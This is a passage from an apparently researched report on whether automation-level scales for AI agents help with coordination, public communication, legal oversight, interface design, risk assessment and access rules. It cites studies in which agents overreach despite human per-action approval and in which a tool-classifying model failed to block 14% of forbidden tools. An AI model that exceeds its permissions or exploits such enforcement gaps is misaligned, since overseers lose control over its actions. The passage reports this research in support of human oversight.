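The links between agents also affect how well a team works. In the September project, early attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. A platform that showed which parts still needed proof solved this by providing what Johnson and colleagues call observability. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in four simulated settings, including a group food order. Groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read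 their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again. This changed how the agents coordinated but could leave each agent's level towards its own user unchanged.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Levels could still help describe such a team if its designers assigned one to each link between its members and showed who can stop whom. The result would be an organisation chart labelled with levels, and most of the useful information would be in the chart's structure.

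### Which uses the evidence supports

For communicating with the public, a short scale is reasonable if it tells people what they have to do. Role names are better than bare numbers, as long as different scales don't use the same name for different roles. Given the poor scores in the survey of car levels, it seems wise to test any names on ordinary users first. A low level shouldn't imply safety, since *Defining AI Agents* warns that people may rely too much even on level 1 agents.

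The case for using a scale of automation levels to define a legal duty of oversight is weak. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, guard against over-reliance, interpret outputs and override them. A level doesn't show whether a person can do any of this. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when they had to approve every action, but they still let through so much that a record of approvals should not count as proof of oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest a better test for organisations that use agents, which is to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. A law could still use levels to define which products it covers.

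Designers can use a level of automation early on to find options for the interface, such as letting the user share the planning. They can't use it to decide what a prompt should show or whether the user can amend a command, so they also need something like the interdependence table.

An agent's autonomy level is one of several inputs to a risk assessment. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same, and conclude that the risks are similar. An assessor also needs to know what the agent can access, whether its actions are reversible and how likely a person is to notice a mistake. Frameworks with separate scores suit risk assessment better than those with a single level, provided that nobody averages the scores.

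The best use for a scale is setting **access rules**, because a company that sets a permission level is making a decision rather than predicting how people will behave. Software can then enforce that level, preferably for particular actions and files instead of for the whole agent. Enforcement can still fail if the software misjudges what a tool does. Yan also tested an AI model that sorted tools into categories so that users' rules could apply to them. Under simulated "never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in a blocked category, on a test set that deliberately included ambiguous tools.
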